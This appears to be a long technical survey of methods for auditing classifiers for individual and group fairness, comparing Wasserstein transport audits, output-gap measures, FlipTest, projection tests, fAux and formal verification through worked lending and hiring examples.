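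*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) concludes that readers should be sceptical of sweeping real-world claims based on experiments with three popular datasets, COMPAS, Adult and German Credit. Researchers keep using them, partly because earlier papers did and results are easy to compare. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses Adult and COMPAS in its experiments as "canonical fairness benchmarks".

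### Later uses and language models

The method has had more influence through software and training than through published audits of deployed systems. IBM's *Papers implemented* lists the paper by Maity and colleagues as the source of the auditing method in the inFairness package. Ehyaei and colleagues use the worst-case problem for training. For some linear models, they replace the search for the worst case with an exact formula that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss.

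No published audit appears to apply the FaiTH statistic or the loss-ratio test to a large language model. The sentiment classifier of Yurochkin and colleagues and the toxicity classifiers built on BERT come closest, but that work was about training classifiers, not auditing them. A transport audit of a chatbot would need a distance between prompts, a correct answer for each prompt, and a search method suited to text, because the small continuous steps of a gradient search don't produce valid sentences.

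Recent audits of language models mostly avoid these requirements. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) presents a test that needs only query access. The auditor chooses a change to the prompt and tests whether the distribution of responses changes, much like a correspondence study with a fixed swap. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues choose queries to reduce uncertainty about a group measure, such as the difference in classification performance between groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how several auditors can pool their queries to compare a model's decision rates for groups such as men and women.

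## What a large or small loss increase shows

Xue and colleagues reason that a fair classifier has a small FaiTH statistic, so a large one is evidence of unfairness. They don't claim that a small statistic shows fairness, although the owner of a classifier that passes will probably read it that way. Either inference can fail even if the auditor has data on the whole population, a complete search and an undisputed metric.

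### Large increases from long moves

The budget limits the average squared distance, so it doesn't limit how far any one person moves. With a budget of 0.01 and a largest possible distance of 1, the auditor can move everybody by 0.1, or move 1 percent of the people to any input as long as their labels stay the same.

| Distance moved | Largest share of people who can move that far |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
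| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 1% |

Suppose a classifier gets every audit case right, and the nearest input it gets wrong is at distance 0.5 for everybody. If people that far apart aren't comparable, the classifier has treated nobody unfairly. But the auditor can still move 4 percent of the people to inputs the classifier gets wrong, and the resulting audit value of 0.04 exceeds the tolerance of 0.0365 from the COMPAS audit. A loss with no upper limit makes the problem worse, because if the loss at some remote input is higher by 10, moving 1 percent of the people there adds 0.1 to the average.

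The auditor can catch this by checking the distances in the unfair map, which are all 0.5 here. A smaller budget also helps, since this classifier's audit value drops to 0.004 at a budget of 0.001. If 4 percent of the people instead had a misclassified counterpart at distance zero, the audit value would be at least 0.04 at any budget.

A more thorough remedy is to cap each move separately at some distance $r$. Research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, usually uses this kind of cap. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case average loss under the cap is the average of each person's worst loss within distance $r$. In the example, a cap of 0.1 gives an audit value of zero. Because the statistic is an ordinary average, the auditor can use the textbook standard error.

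If nobody moves farther than $r$, the average squared distance is at most $r^2$. Every plan that respects the cap is therefore possible with a budget of $r^2$, so the audit value under the cap is at most the value under the budget. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that an attacker with an average budget can do more damage by changing images near the decision boundary only slightly and using the rest of the budget on images farther away.

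They also derive approximations for small changes and a smooth loss, which show another effect of choosing between an average budget and a cap. A person's slope is the rate at which their loss rises with distance. The loss increase is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the root mean square of the slopes with a budget of $\varepsilon$, and about $r$ times their average with a cap of $r$. Suppose everyone has a slope of 1 under one classifier, while under another 1 percent of people have a slope of 10 and the rest have a slope of 0. A budget of 0.0001 gives an increase of about 0.01 for both classifiers. A cap of 0.01 gives about 0.01 for the first but only 0.001 for the second. An average budget is therefore better at revealing harsh treatment of a few people, which is an argument for keeping it.

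A cap can also make the audit value very sensitive to small errors in the metric. If everybody's nearest error is at distance 0.1, a cap of 0.1 gives an audit value of 1. A metric that overstates distances by 1 percent would reduce that value to 0, while the value with a budget of 0.01 would fall only from 1 to 0.98. An auditor with a rough metric may do better to keep the budget and report how much of the increase comes from long moves.

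### Small increases that hide unequal treatment

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, describes a group of similar people in which only one gets a favourable decision. Suppose the group has 100 people, all at distance zero from one another and all good borrowers, and the bank approves one. The auditor can move that person to the position of someone the bank refused, which adds 0.01 to the average loss. The other 99 already have the maximum loss of 1, so moving them adds nothing. The audit value is 0.01, although 99 people could complain that somebody just like them got a loan.

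The people the classifier treats worst thus contribute nothing to the audit value, except as destinations for others.

For the same reason, the audit value can be much larger than a mistreated group's share of the applicants. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses all 10 members of a group among 2,000 applicants, a share of 0.005, and correctly approves everyone else. If the metric ignores group membership, the other 1,990 people can all move to the position of a group member, which gives an audit value of 0.995.

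Unequal treatment produces only a small loss increase if few people are comparable to the victims. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, 10 men and 10 women, and the metric ignores sex but places these 20 far from everyone else. The bank approves the men and refuses the women, though all 20 would repay, and it makes no mistakes about the other applicants. At zero budget, only moving the 10 men increases the loss, so the audit value is 0.005, far below the COMPAS tolerance.

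An auditor who suspects this can audit the 20 people separately. Their audit value is 0.5, with a lower confidence limit of about 0.3, so even 20 people are enough to reject. Detecting a weaker effect would take more people, and an auditor who tests many groups must allow for extra false alarms. If all the groups are treated fairly, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

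*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* notes that a single auditor rarely has a set of queries that is both large and representative. Pooling several auditors' queries helps, but when their populations contain the groups in different proportions, the gap in decision rates can favor one group in each population and the other group in the pooled data. Loss increases from moves at distance zero don't reverse in this way, because each person is compared with their own counterpart and the pooled increase is therefore a weighted average of the separate ones.

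### Biased and missing comparisons between labels

Biased labels can raise the audit value as well as lower it. Imagine 100 men and 100 women with the same record who all do their jobs well. A classifier recommends the men and rejects the women. With correct labels, it is right about the men, who can all move to a rejected counterpart, and the audit value is 0.5. If prejudiced managers had instead labelled all the women "poor", the classifier would match every label and the audit value would be 1, so the audit would still detect the prejudice the classifier had copied.

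This works only because the auditor submits the man's record with the sex changed and keeps his label. If the auditor instead compared the losses of real people, each with their own label, the audit value would be zero, because all the men are "good" and all the women "poor", so no man could be compared with a woman. Any search limited to observed people should therefore limit only the features and let each person keep their label when they move, as Vargo and colleagues do.

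Label bias is harder to detect when it works through a feature that the metric treats as relevant. If managers rate graduates of a women's college as poor regardless of their work, a classifier that rejects them all makes no errors on them by those labels. Because the metric treats the college as relevant, the audit can't move anyone to or from it, and the audit value is zero. With correct labels the value would still be zero, but the classifier's errors would be concentrated among that college's graduates, which would at least be a warning. The college may even be in the metric because it predicts the biased ratings so well. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be biased in ways their framework can't address either.

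A classifier can also be wrong about everyone, in which case no move can raise the loss and the audit value is zero. Zero is the right value for a bank that refuses all its applicants, but a classifier that treats similar people unequally can get the same value. For example, a company used to demand more of women than of men in interviews, so among employees with the same written record, the women now do well and the men do badly. A classifier that imitates the old hiring decisions recommends the men and rejects the women. It is wrong about all of them, so the audit value is zero even though sex alone determines every recommendation.

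### Comparing outputs instead of losses

Yurochkin and Sun avoid this problem by leaving the labels out. They keep the search over transport plans but replace the loss increase with the distance between the classifier's outputs before and after the move:

$$R(h) = \sup_{\Pi}\, E_\Pi\big[d_y(h(X), h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\Pi\big[d(X,X')\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ is the input of a person from the population, $X'$ is the input the plan moves that person to, and $d_y$ measures the difference between two outputs. A classifier is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-distributionally individually fair if $R(h) \le \delta$. For the company that rejects women, $R(h)$ is 1 at any budget, because changing the sex on a record changes every recommendation.

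When there are more than two categories, outputs can also differ without changing the loss if both are wrong. Yurochkin and Sun trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. Suppose such a classifier labels a nurse a surgeon when the biography says "he" and a dentist when it says "she". Both errors have a loss of 1, so an audit that counts errors finds no difference.

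The dual has the same form as before, with one unknown price:

$$R(h) = \inf_{\nu \ge 0}\Big\{\nu\varepsilon + E\Big[\sup_{x'}\, d_y(h(X),h(x')) - \nu\, d(X,x')\Big]\Big\}.$$

An auditor can therefore use the same kind of search without labels. This makes audit data cheaper to collect and lets the auditor include people whose outcome nobody knows, such as applicants the bank refused.

The auditor has to choose $d_y$, and the choice affects how far apart two predictions are. If a classifier gives one person a 99 percent chance of repaying and another 99.9 percent, the predictions differ by 0.009 in probability but by 2.3 in log-odds, a common scale for the raw outputs of neural networks.

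Yurochkin and Sun use the plain distance in the budget instead of its square, which makes long moves easier. A budget of 0.1 lets everybody move by 0.1, but it could also let 10 percent of the people move a distance of 1. With squared distances, a budget that lets everybody move by 0.1 could let only 1 percent move that far. The auditor therefore needs to check a large $R(h)$ for long moves, as with a large audit value.

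### A limit on how many people can face a gap

A small $R(h)$ is more informative. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if a classifier is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-distributionally individually fair, then at most a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of people have somebody within distance $\varepsilon$ whose output differs from theirs by $\tau$ or more.

This follows from moving each person to whoever within distance $\varepsilon$ has the output that differs most from theirs. Nobody moves farther than $\varepsilon$, so the average distance is within the budget, and the average output gap cannot exceed $\delta$. If more than a share $\delta/\tau$ of people had a gap of at least $\tau$, their gaps alone would push the average above $\delta$.

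With $\delta = 0.02$, at most 4 percent of people can face a gap of 0.5, and at most 10 percent can face a gap of 0.2. The bound does not restrict which people these are, so if a minority makes up 4 percent of the population, every one of its members could face a gap of 0.5.

The same argument applies to the original audit. If the audit value is $\delta$ at a budget of $r^2$, then at most a share $\delta/\tau$ of people can move to an input within distance $r$ that raises their loss by $\tau$ or more, with their label unchanged. For the bank that approved one good borrower out of 100, $\delta$ is 0.01, and only 1 percent of the applicants could move to an input that raised their loss. The bound on outputs is more useful because it counts changes in output in either direction, not only those that raise the loss. Each of the 99 refused applicants also has a counterpart with a different output,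 so $R(h)$ is 1.

The theorem is about the population, but an auditor has only a sample. Yurochkin and Sun bound the difference between the population and sample values for all classifiers of a given type, because they also use the sample for training. One term in their bound is $48/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ when the largest distances between inputs and between outputs are both 1. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that term is 4.8 for 10,000 people, although $R(h)$ cannot exceed 1. It drops to 0.1 only at about 23 million people. An auditor of one finished classifier doesn't need a bound that covers all the others and would do better with a confidence interval for that classifier alone.

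### Whether fairness should depend on accuracy

Yurochkin and Sun object that a definition based on loss ties fairness to accuracy, when the two goals usually conflict. Part of their objection concerns training with SenSR, which rewards accuracy directly. They prefer to add $R(h)$ to the ordinary loss with an adjustable weight, so a developer can decide how much accuracy to give up. They illustrate this with training data in which similar people have different labels. As the weight on fairness increases, the classifier gradually stops reproducing that difference.

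The audit value subtracts the average loss but still depends partly on accuracy. If sex alone determines every prediction, and the metric ignores sex, everyone the classifier gets right can move to an error, so the audit value equals the accuracy. A classifier that is 90 percent accurate then has an audit value of 0.9, and one that is 60 percent accurate has a value of 0.6. Oddly, the less accurate classifier gets the better fairness result, although both discriminate completely.

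Similar outputs usually imply similar losses, so Yurochkin and Sun call their requirement of similar outputs the stronger one. The implication holds for errors and for any loss that changes at a limited rate with the output, but it can fail for the logarithmic loss. If two people who repaid had predicted probabilities of repaying of 0.001 and 0.0001, their outputs are almost equal but their losses differ by 2.3.

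The experiments give only modest support for preferring outputs. Yurochkin and Sun swapped 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "straight", in online comments and counted how often a toxicity classifier made the same decision for all 50 versions of a comment. An ordinary classifier did so for 62.1 percent of the comments, one trained with SenSR for 72.9 percent and one trained with SenSeI, their output-based method, for 77.3 percent. The last two figures varied by more than 4 points between repetitions. Balanced accuracy was 80.7, 79.4 and 79.1 percent respectively. On the occupation task, the two fair methods were practically equal, and neither lost accuracy.

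The result on Adult was mixed. SenSeI gave the husband and wife versions of a person the same prediction 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for SenSR. When race and gender changed instead, SenSeI was less consistent, at 96.3 percent compared with 98.4 percent for SenSR. Its balanced accuracy was also about two points lower.

The loss is also worth keeping because, as Maity and colleagues point out, it can sometimes measure the harm a classifier does. For example, if a court counted wrongly detaining somebody as five times as bad as wrongly releasing somebody, the audit would give more weight to differences that lead to detention. An output distance gives the same weight to a change in either direction, whoever it affects.

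Labels also help distinguish good treatment from bad. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024) proposes a stricter requirement called robust individual fairness, under which similar people must get predictions that agree with the same correct answer, even after someone tampers with the inputs. Giving two similar people the same wrong answer would violate it. Neither the audit value nor $R(h)$ detects this, because both measure only differences. An auditor who has labels can report the average loss, the audit value and the output gap together, since all three come from the same outputs.

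### Finite evidence and the direction of unfairness

Ben-David and colleagues start with the example of a university applicant who is rejected and later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The rejection was a mistake but not necessarily unfair. The applicant would have a much stronger case for unfairness if a friend from the same school had been admitted with lower grades. They argue that a decision can be unfair only in comparison with how others fared, though it can be right or wrong on its own.

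They add that a violation of individual fairness should come with finite evidence, meaning a small set of people and decisions that proves the violation whatever happened to everyone else. Under Dwork and colleagues' condition, two people and their decisions are enough once the metric and the Lipschitz constant are fixed. No such set can prove a violation of equal approval rates, because an owner can add people to the data until the rates match.

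The verdict of a transport audit can also depend on how many well-treated people are in the sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a misclassified counterpart at distance zero, and no other move is possible. The audit value is 0.05, which is above the COMPAS tolerance. Adding 500 people whom the classifier treats well lowers the value to 0.033, which is below the tolerance, although nothing has changed for the original 50. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that the auditor can detect only "aggregate violations".

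The unfair map supplies finite evidence, because each pair in it remains valid however many people the auditor adds. An auditor should therefore publish the pairs, or keep them for the people concerned, rather than report only the average. It also matters whether the second member of a pair is a real person. Ben-David and colleagues warn that a measure that allows hypothetical people may be too conservative. A rejected applicant will also probably persuade a court more easily by pointing to a real person than to an invented one.

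They also want the evidence to identify who was mistreated. The condition of Dwork and colleagues does not, since a violation shows only that two outputs are too far apart. The loss does suggest who was treated worse, but it can be wrong. In the COMPAS audit, the plan moved older Black men who had reoffended to white women with the same record, because the classifier wrongly predicted that such women would not reoffend. The loss is higher on the women, even though they get the better outcome. To identify the men as the ones treated worse, the auditor has to state that a low-risk prediction is preferable.

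With such an order, the auditor can calculate the share of people who have a similar person treated better. For the 100 similar applicants of whom the bank approved one, this gives a very different picture from the audit value:

| Measure | All 100 would repay | None would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Audit value, counting errors | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Output gap $R(h)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Share with a similar person treated better | 0.99 | 0.99 |
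| Share of decisions to change for equal treatment | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row is another measure that Ben-David and colleagues propose. Its value is small because the bank can treat everyone equally by refusing the one applicant it approved. As they point out, that would leave one person worse off and change nothing for the others. A low value here doesn't mean that few people have grounds for complaint.

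Averaging the third measure within each group handles rare groups better. Among the 20 applicants with foreign qualifications, all the women have a similar person who is treated better, and none of the men do. A measure without a direction cannot show this because it counts both members of each pair, which gives the men and the women the same score. Yurochkin and Sun's output gap has this defect, but an auditor can fix it by keeping the sign of the difference.

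*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a signed audit, which estimates how many points the features that stand in for a protected attribute add to or subtract from each person's score. On the Adult data, these features added 7.49 points on average for the privileged sex and subtracted 7.95 for the other. This 15.44-point difference was in the same direction as the gap in favourable predictions between the groups. So signed differences for individuals can explain a group gap, which an unsigned average cannot do.

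### Whether the owner answers honestly

All of these measures depend on the owner answering the auditor's queries with the classifier that makes the real decisions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, warn that an owner who recognises an audit may answer differently, and that a few altered answers can reverse the verdict. They propose that the owner answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. They analyse approval rates, but a transport audit could use the same protection if the auditor chooses the inputs beforehand. A gradient search is harder to protect this way because each step depends on the previous answer.

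An honest owner may also replace the classifier after the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which replacements leave a chosen group measure unchanged, so that its audited value still applies. It does not cover loss increases within a transport budget, so the auditor would have to query the new classifier after an update.

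## Other audits that pair people or transport distributions

A lending rule can pass a transport audit and fail other fairness tests on the same data, or the other way round. Eight loan applicants are enough to show this. All of them would repay. The four men have savings of 4, 5, 6 and 7 thousand dollars, and the four women have 2, 3, 4 and 5 thousand. The lender is considering three rules:

- The common rule approves anyone with savings above 4.5 thousand.
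- The split rule approves men above 5.5 thousand and women above 3.5 thousand.
- The starter rule approves men above 5.5 thousand and women above 4.5 thousand. It also approves women below 2.5 thousand, who qualify for a starter loan.

Suppose the metric ignores sex but counts savings, each refusal has a loss of 1, and the budget is zero. The auditor can then change only an applicant's sex. Under the common rule, this never changes a decision, so the audit value is 0. Under the split rule, women with savings of 4 and 5 thousand get loans, but men with the same savings don't. A quarter of the mass can therefore move from approval to refusal, so the audit value is 0.25. The starter rule also has an audit value of 0.25, because of the women with 2 and 5 thousand.

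### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) transports one protected group onto another. For example, it pairs each woman with a man and checks whether the classifier treats the two differently. The pairing minimises the average squared sum of feature differences. Everyone must have a partner, however dissimilar, so there is no similarity budget. The women whose decisions differ from their partners' form the flipset. The auditor needs query access and everyone's group membership, but needs labels only to compare people with the same true outcome.

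With a single feature, the optimal pairing matches people by rank, so the woman with 2 thousand is paired with the man with 4, the woman with 3 with the man with 5, and so on. Under the common rule, the women with 3 and 4 thousand are refused and their partners are approved, so both women are in the flipset. Under the split rule, the flipset is empty. Under the starter rule, the woman with 2 thousand does better than her partner and the woman with 4 thousand does worse.

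Each man is the partner of exactly one woman, so the number of women who do worse than their partners, minus the number who do better, equals the number of men approved minus the number of women approved. Black and colleagues prove that the two parts of the flipset are therefore equal in size exactly when the approval rates are equal. If the two parts are equal but large, there may be unequal treatment within the groups despite the equal rates.

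Exact pairings change a lot from sample to sample and don't cover new people. Black and colleagues therefore train a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates partners and another is trained to distinguish them from real people. They tested it on synthetic hiring data with two features, work experience and hair length, and a classifier trained to equalise hiring rates. The classifier hired 27 percent of 10,000 men and 30 percent of 10,000 women, but 715 women did worse than their partners and 1,215 did better. The women who did better had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their partners' on average. The classifier was using hair length as a stand-in for sex, which helped long-haired applicants and hurt short-haired ones.

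These counts also show an error in the pairing. They differ by 500, but with an exact pairing they would differ by about 300, the gap in hires. The invented men evidently got the job less often than real men. FlipTest has no threshold that controls false alarms. As a benchmark, Black and colleagues mapped a distribution onto itself, and about 3 percent of people still flipped.

Pairing everybody also creates doubtful comparisons. Black et al. used a Chicago police dataset to match Black people with white people, all with high true risk scores. The white group was much younger, so some older Black people were matched with young white people. The classifier relied heavily on age and rated 102 of the Black people as low risk but their partners as high risk. A transport audit that includes age in its distance measure would count the age difference in such a pair against the budget.

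A flip therefore compares people with similar standing in their own groups, who may have quite different records. As with causal metrics, people can dispute whether a lender may count differences that unfair treatment caused. Black and colleagues treat the flipset as a starting point for an investigation, which seems right. (Transport can also compare outcomes directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, use it to tell apart two admission policies that both accept 25 percent, one by lottery and one by grades.)

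### Projection tests

In a transport audit, the auditor fixes the amount of transport and looks for the worst result. In a projection test, the auditor fixes the result, equal treatment of the groups, and looks for the least transport that achieves it:

$$\min_Q\; W(Q,P_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(Q) = 0.$$

Here $\text{gap}(Q)$ is the difference between the groups on some measure when the cases follow the distribution $Q$. Mass cannot move between groups or between labels. A large minimum is evidence against group fairness.

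Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach for logistic regression in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*. Their test compares the two groups' average predicted probability of a positive outcome among people whose label is positive. The auditor needs the classifier's coefficients because they set the direction along which cases are moved, up for one group and down for the other. The test is very conservative in small samples. In simulations with a fair classifier and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it rejected 0.7 percent of the time with 100 cases and 4.25 percent with 500.

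Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* that average probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a classifier gives one group a score of 2 and another a score of −2, which correspond to probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. Dividing all the coefficients by 100 changes the probabilities to 50.5 and 49.5 percent. The gap nearly disappears, but the classifier still approves the first group and refuses the second.

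Si and colleagues test the decisions themselves. Let $d_i$ be the distance from case $i$ to the nearest input that gets the opposite decision, and $p_i$ the share of that case's mass to move there. The auditor minimises $\frac1n\sum_i p_i d_i$ subject to closing the gap. For a single fairness measure, the auditor can solve this by sorting the moves by how much of the gap each closes per unit of distance, then making them in that order, largest first, until the gap is gone. The earlier calculation for a loss that counts errors sorted cases in much the same way, but stopped when the budget ran out.

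The common rule approves three of the four men and one of the four women. The cheapest way to equalise the rates is to move the man with 5 thousand just below the cutoff and the woman with 4 thousand just above it. Each moves by 0.5, so the projection distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/8 = 0.125. The other two rules already approve half of each group, so their distance is zero. The three methods therefore give three different patterns:

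| | Common rule | Split rule | Starter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, men and women | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Audit value at zero budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| FlipTest: women who do worse, better | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Projection distance | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. The common rule treats people with equal savings alike and leaves most of the women without loans. The split rule closes the gap in loans between men and women by treating those with equal savings differently. An auditor who reports only one row takes a side on whether savings justify a difference.

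A positive projection distance can also be due to chance. The test statistic is the distance times the number of people, here 8 × 0.125 = 1. Under Si and colleagues' large-sample formula, the 5 percent threshold is about 1.4 if a quarter of the applicants fall within each thousand dollars near the cutoff. The auditor therefore can't reject fairness with eight people, but could with 80 in the same proportions, because the statistic would be 10.

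The metric matters much less here than in a transport audit. For small gaps and large samples, the statistic is roughly $n g^2/(2S)$ and the threshold is $3.84\,\sigma^2/(2S)$, where $g$ is the gap in rates, $\sigma^2/n$ is its sampling variance, and $S$ contains everything that depends on distance. $S$ cancels when the auditor compares the statistic with the threshold, which leaves the ordinary test for a difference between two rates. The metric still determines which people move.

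Si and colleagues split the COMPAS data 1,000 times and used their projection test to check whether two classifiers recognised positive cases equally often in both groups. The test rejected equality in every split for an ordinary support vector machine and in 16.6 percent of splits for a classifier trained for fairness. Welch's test, a standard comparison of two averages, rejected it in 100 and 16.1 percent of splits, respectively. The projection test is more useful when several measures must be equal at once, because Welch's test handles only one. Si and colleagues also allow a tolerance for the gap between the groups.

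Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extend the test to models that predict a number, such as a grade. For a linear model and a test of equal average predictions, their statistic before multiplication by $n$ simplifies to

$$\frac{p_0\,p_1\,g^2}{\|\rho\|^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the data, $g$ is the gap in average predictions, and $\rho$ is the vector of coefficients. With two equal groups, a gap of 1 gives 0.25 if the coefficient vector has length 1, but only 0.0625 if it has length 2. Smaller changes in the data are enough to close the gap when the model responds strongly to them. The distance is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone is harmed.

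Li and colleagues tested whether six models that predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students give girls and boys equal predictions on average. The test rejected equality for all six models on Portuguese grades and for none on mathematics grades. Five of the models predicted higher Portuguese grades for girls, by 0.25 to 0.38 points on a 20-point scale. The sixth predicted higher Portuguese grades for boys by only 0.07 points, but the test still rejected equality, so a rejection doesn't mean that the gap is large. It also doesn't mean that the predictions are wrong, because the test doesn't compare them with the grades the students earned.

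### Comparing gradients with fAux

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, avoid moving people altogether. They train an auxiliary model $g$ to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then compare its gradient with that of the classifier $f$. To first order, the smallest change in the features that raises $g$ by one unit is $\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|^2$. The effect of that change on the classifier is therefore

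$$\frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

If the absolute value exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the person as a possible victim of unfair treatment.

In the earlier example with career breaks and savings, the auxiliary model's probability of "woman" might have the gradient (0.4, −0.3) at one applicant, and the probability of approval might have the gradient (−0.1, 0.05). The formula then gives (−0.04 − 0.015)/0.25 = −0.22. Making the applicant look like a woman instead of a man would reduce the probability of approval by about 22 percentage points if the gradients stayed the same.

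Where a confident classifier's output is nearly flat, fAux reports almost nothing, though a complete search for the unfair map could still find a reversal farther away. fAux also needs gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees. But the auditor doesn't have to choose a similarity metric or search for pairs. The auxiliary model's gradient partly replaces the metric by marking the sensitive direction at each point.

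Castiglione and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data for which they knew who was treated unfairly. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every unfairly treated person ranks above everyone else. These are the results for two datasets with the strongest bias, one with the features carrying the protected attribute in separate columns and one with them mixed into all the others:

| Method | Separate features | Mixed features |
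|---|---|---|
| fAux | 1.000 | 0.311 |
| fAux with normalised gradients | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Unfair map | 0.820 | 0.576 |
| FlipTest | 0.633 | 0.433 |

Normalising divides each gradient by its length. This helped a great deal on the mixed data, but it discards the size of the effect. In the loan applicant example, the normalised score is −0.98, and it would still be −0.98 if the classifier's slopes were a hundred times smaller and the effect were only 0.2 percentage points. An auditor should therefore report the unnormalised score as well.

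The comparison probably favours fAux, because Castiglione and colleagues defined unfairness as dependence on the protected attribute, which is what fAux estimates. They also gave the unfair map a metric based on a linear auxiliary model, while fAux used a more flexible one. However, fAux sometimes did no better than guessing on data with weak bias.

### Formal verification

The methods described so far work with averages or with the people in a sample. In formal verification, the auditor tries to prove that no two similar inputs, real or hypothetical, get outputs that differ by more than a chosen amount. If the proof fails, the auditor looks for a counterexample. Castiglione and colleagues describe work by John and co-authors (2020) in which the search covers the whole neighbourhood of an input and yields a bound on how far the output can change.

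The proof is short for a linear score. Suppose the score is $0.3x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and the metric is Euclidean distance. The coefficient vector has length 0.5, so the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and any two applicants within 0.2 of each other have scores that differ by at most 0.1. The proof uses no data, so the result has no sampling error. If the auditor allows a difference of only 0.08, the score fails for a pair in which one applicant is higher by 0.12 in the first feature and 0.16 in the second. These applicants are 0.2 apart, and their scores differ by 0.1.

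Final decisions are harder to certify than scores because almost any lender with a cutoff would fail a strict requirement that similar people get the same decision. The auditor can still certify individual applicants. For example, an applicant whose score is 0.15 above the cutoff has no refused neighbour within a distance of 0.2.

Neural networks have so many interacting parts that an exact search may take too long. The auditor can instead calculate an upper bound on the change in the output. A small enough bound proves the claim, but a large one may only mean that the calculation was too rough, so the answer can remain undecided. The auditor needs the network's parameters for both methods.

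Verification needs only query access when there are few inputs, as in the COMPAS audit of Xue and colleagues. There, it would reject any classifier with a positive FaiTH statistic, even one well within the tolerance. A single bad pair is enough for rejection, even if hardly anyone resembles the people in it, and the auditor does not learn how many people the problem affects. Li and colleagues similarly criticize methods that search for individual violations.

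### Group gaps in a shifted population

The audit closest to the transport audit in its mathematics concerns a different kind of fairness. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the largest gap between groups within a Wasserstein distance of the data:

$$\max_Q\; |\text{gap}(Q)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(Q,P_n) \le \varepsilon.$$

With squared distances, the budget is $\delta^2$. As in the projection tests, each person's group and label stay fixed. The auditor needs everyone's group and distance from the decision boundary. Finding that distance is the slow part, and for smooth classifiers the auditor uses gradients. The rest is another sorting problem, in which the auditor first makes the moves that widen the gap most per unit of budget.

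Under the common rule, the man with 4 thousand and the woman with 5 thousand are each 0.5 from the cutoff, and moving either across it has a transport cost of 0.25 per unit of mass. A budget of 0.01 therefore covers moving 4 percent of the mass. Each group is half of the data, so this can raise the gap in approval rates by 0.08, from 0.50 to 0.58. With the same budget, the transport audit also moves 4 percent of the mass, from applicants with 5 thousand to just below the cutoff, and gives an audit value of 0.04.

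The calculations are nearly identical, but they support different claims. In the group audit, each distribution in the ball represents a population the classifier might be used on. Next year's applicants may have slightly different savings, or this year's sample may have been unrepresentative. The audit therefore gives a conditional forecast that the gap will be at most 0.58 if the real population lies within the ball. Auditors can check that condition against later data.

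The transport audit compares how the classifier treats similar people, so its result holds even if the real population never changes. That result fails if the metric measures similarity incorrectly, whereas a forecast fails if the population changes more than expected.

A transport audit for sex discrimination usually assigns zero transport cost to a change of sex, because the auditor wants to compare men with women. The group audit forbids that change, because the groups must stay fixed while the gap between them changes. An auditor therefore can't take the radius or the metric from one audit and use it in the other.

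The forecast is much worse when a group is small. If a minority is 5 percent of the population, moving 1 percent of the total mass within it changes its approval rate by 20 percentage points. Ehyaei and colleagues also find that the worst-case gap grows quickly when people lie up to the decision boundary. With squared distances and a small budget, the increase is proportional to the cube root of the budget, as it was for the lender with an income cutoff.

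They tested the method on applications for home-equity credit. They drew 1,000 cases, trained a classifier and calculated the worst-case gap with $\delta = 0.01$, then repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was typically larger than the gap in the full dataset, as intended. They also prove that, for a large enough sample, the worst-case gap is at least as large as the true gap with a chosen probability. The necessary sample size and radius depend on constants whose values they don't give, so an auditor can't look up the right radius. No one can prove from past data how far next year's population will shift.

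### The methods compared

The guarantees in the table assume a complete search where one is necessary. The large-sample guarantees may not hold for a sample of a few dozen people.

| Method | Question | Access and data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport audit | How much can the average loss rise when similar people replace those in the data? | Queries, labels and a similarity metric; usually gradients for continuous features | Limits false alarms in large samples, given the metric, budget and tolerance |
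| FlipTest | Whose decision differs from that of a partner in the other group? | Queries and group membership | None; gives a list of people to investigate |
| Projection test | How little must the data move for the groups to be treated equally? | Group membership, labels for some measures, and distances to the boundary or gradients | Limits false alarms about group fairness in large samples |
| fAux | Does the output change in the direction that predicts the protected attribute? | Gradients, and group membership to train the auxiliary model | None; gives each person a score |
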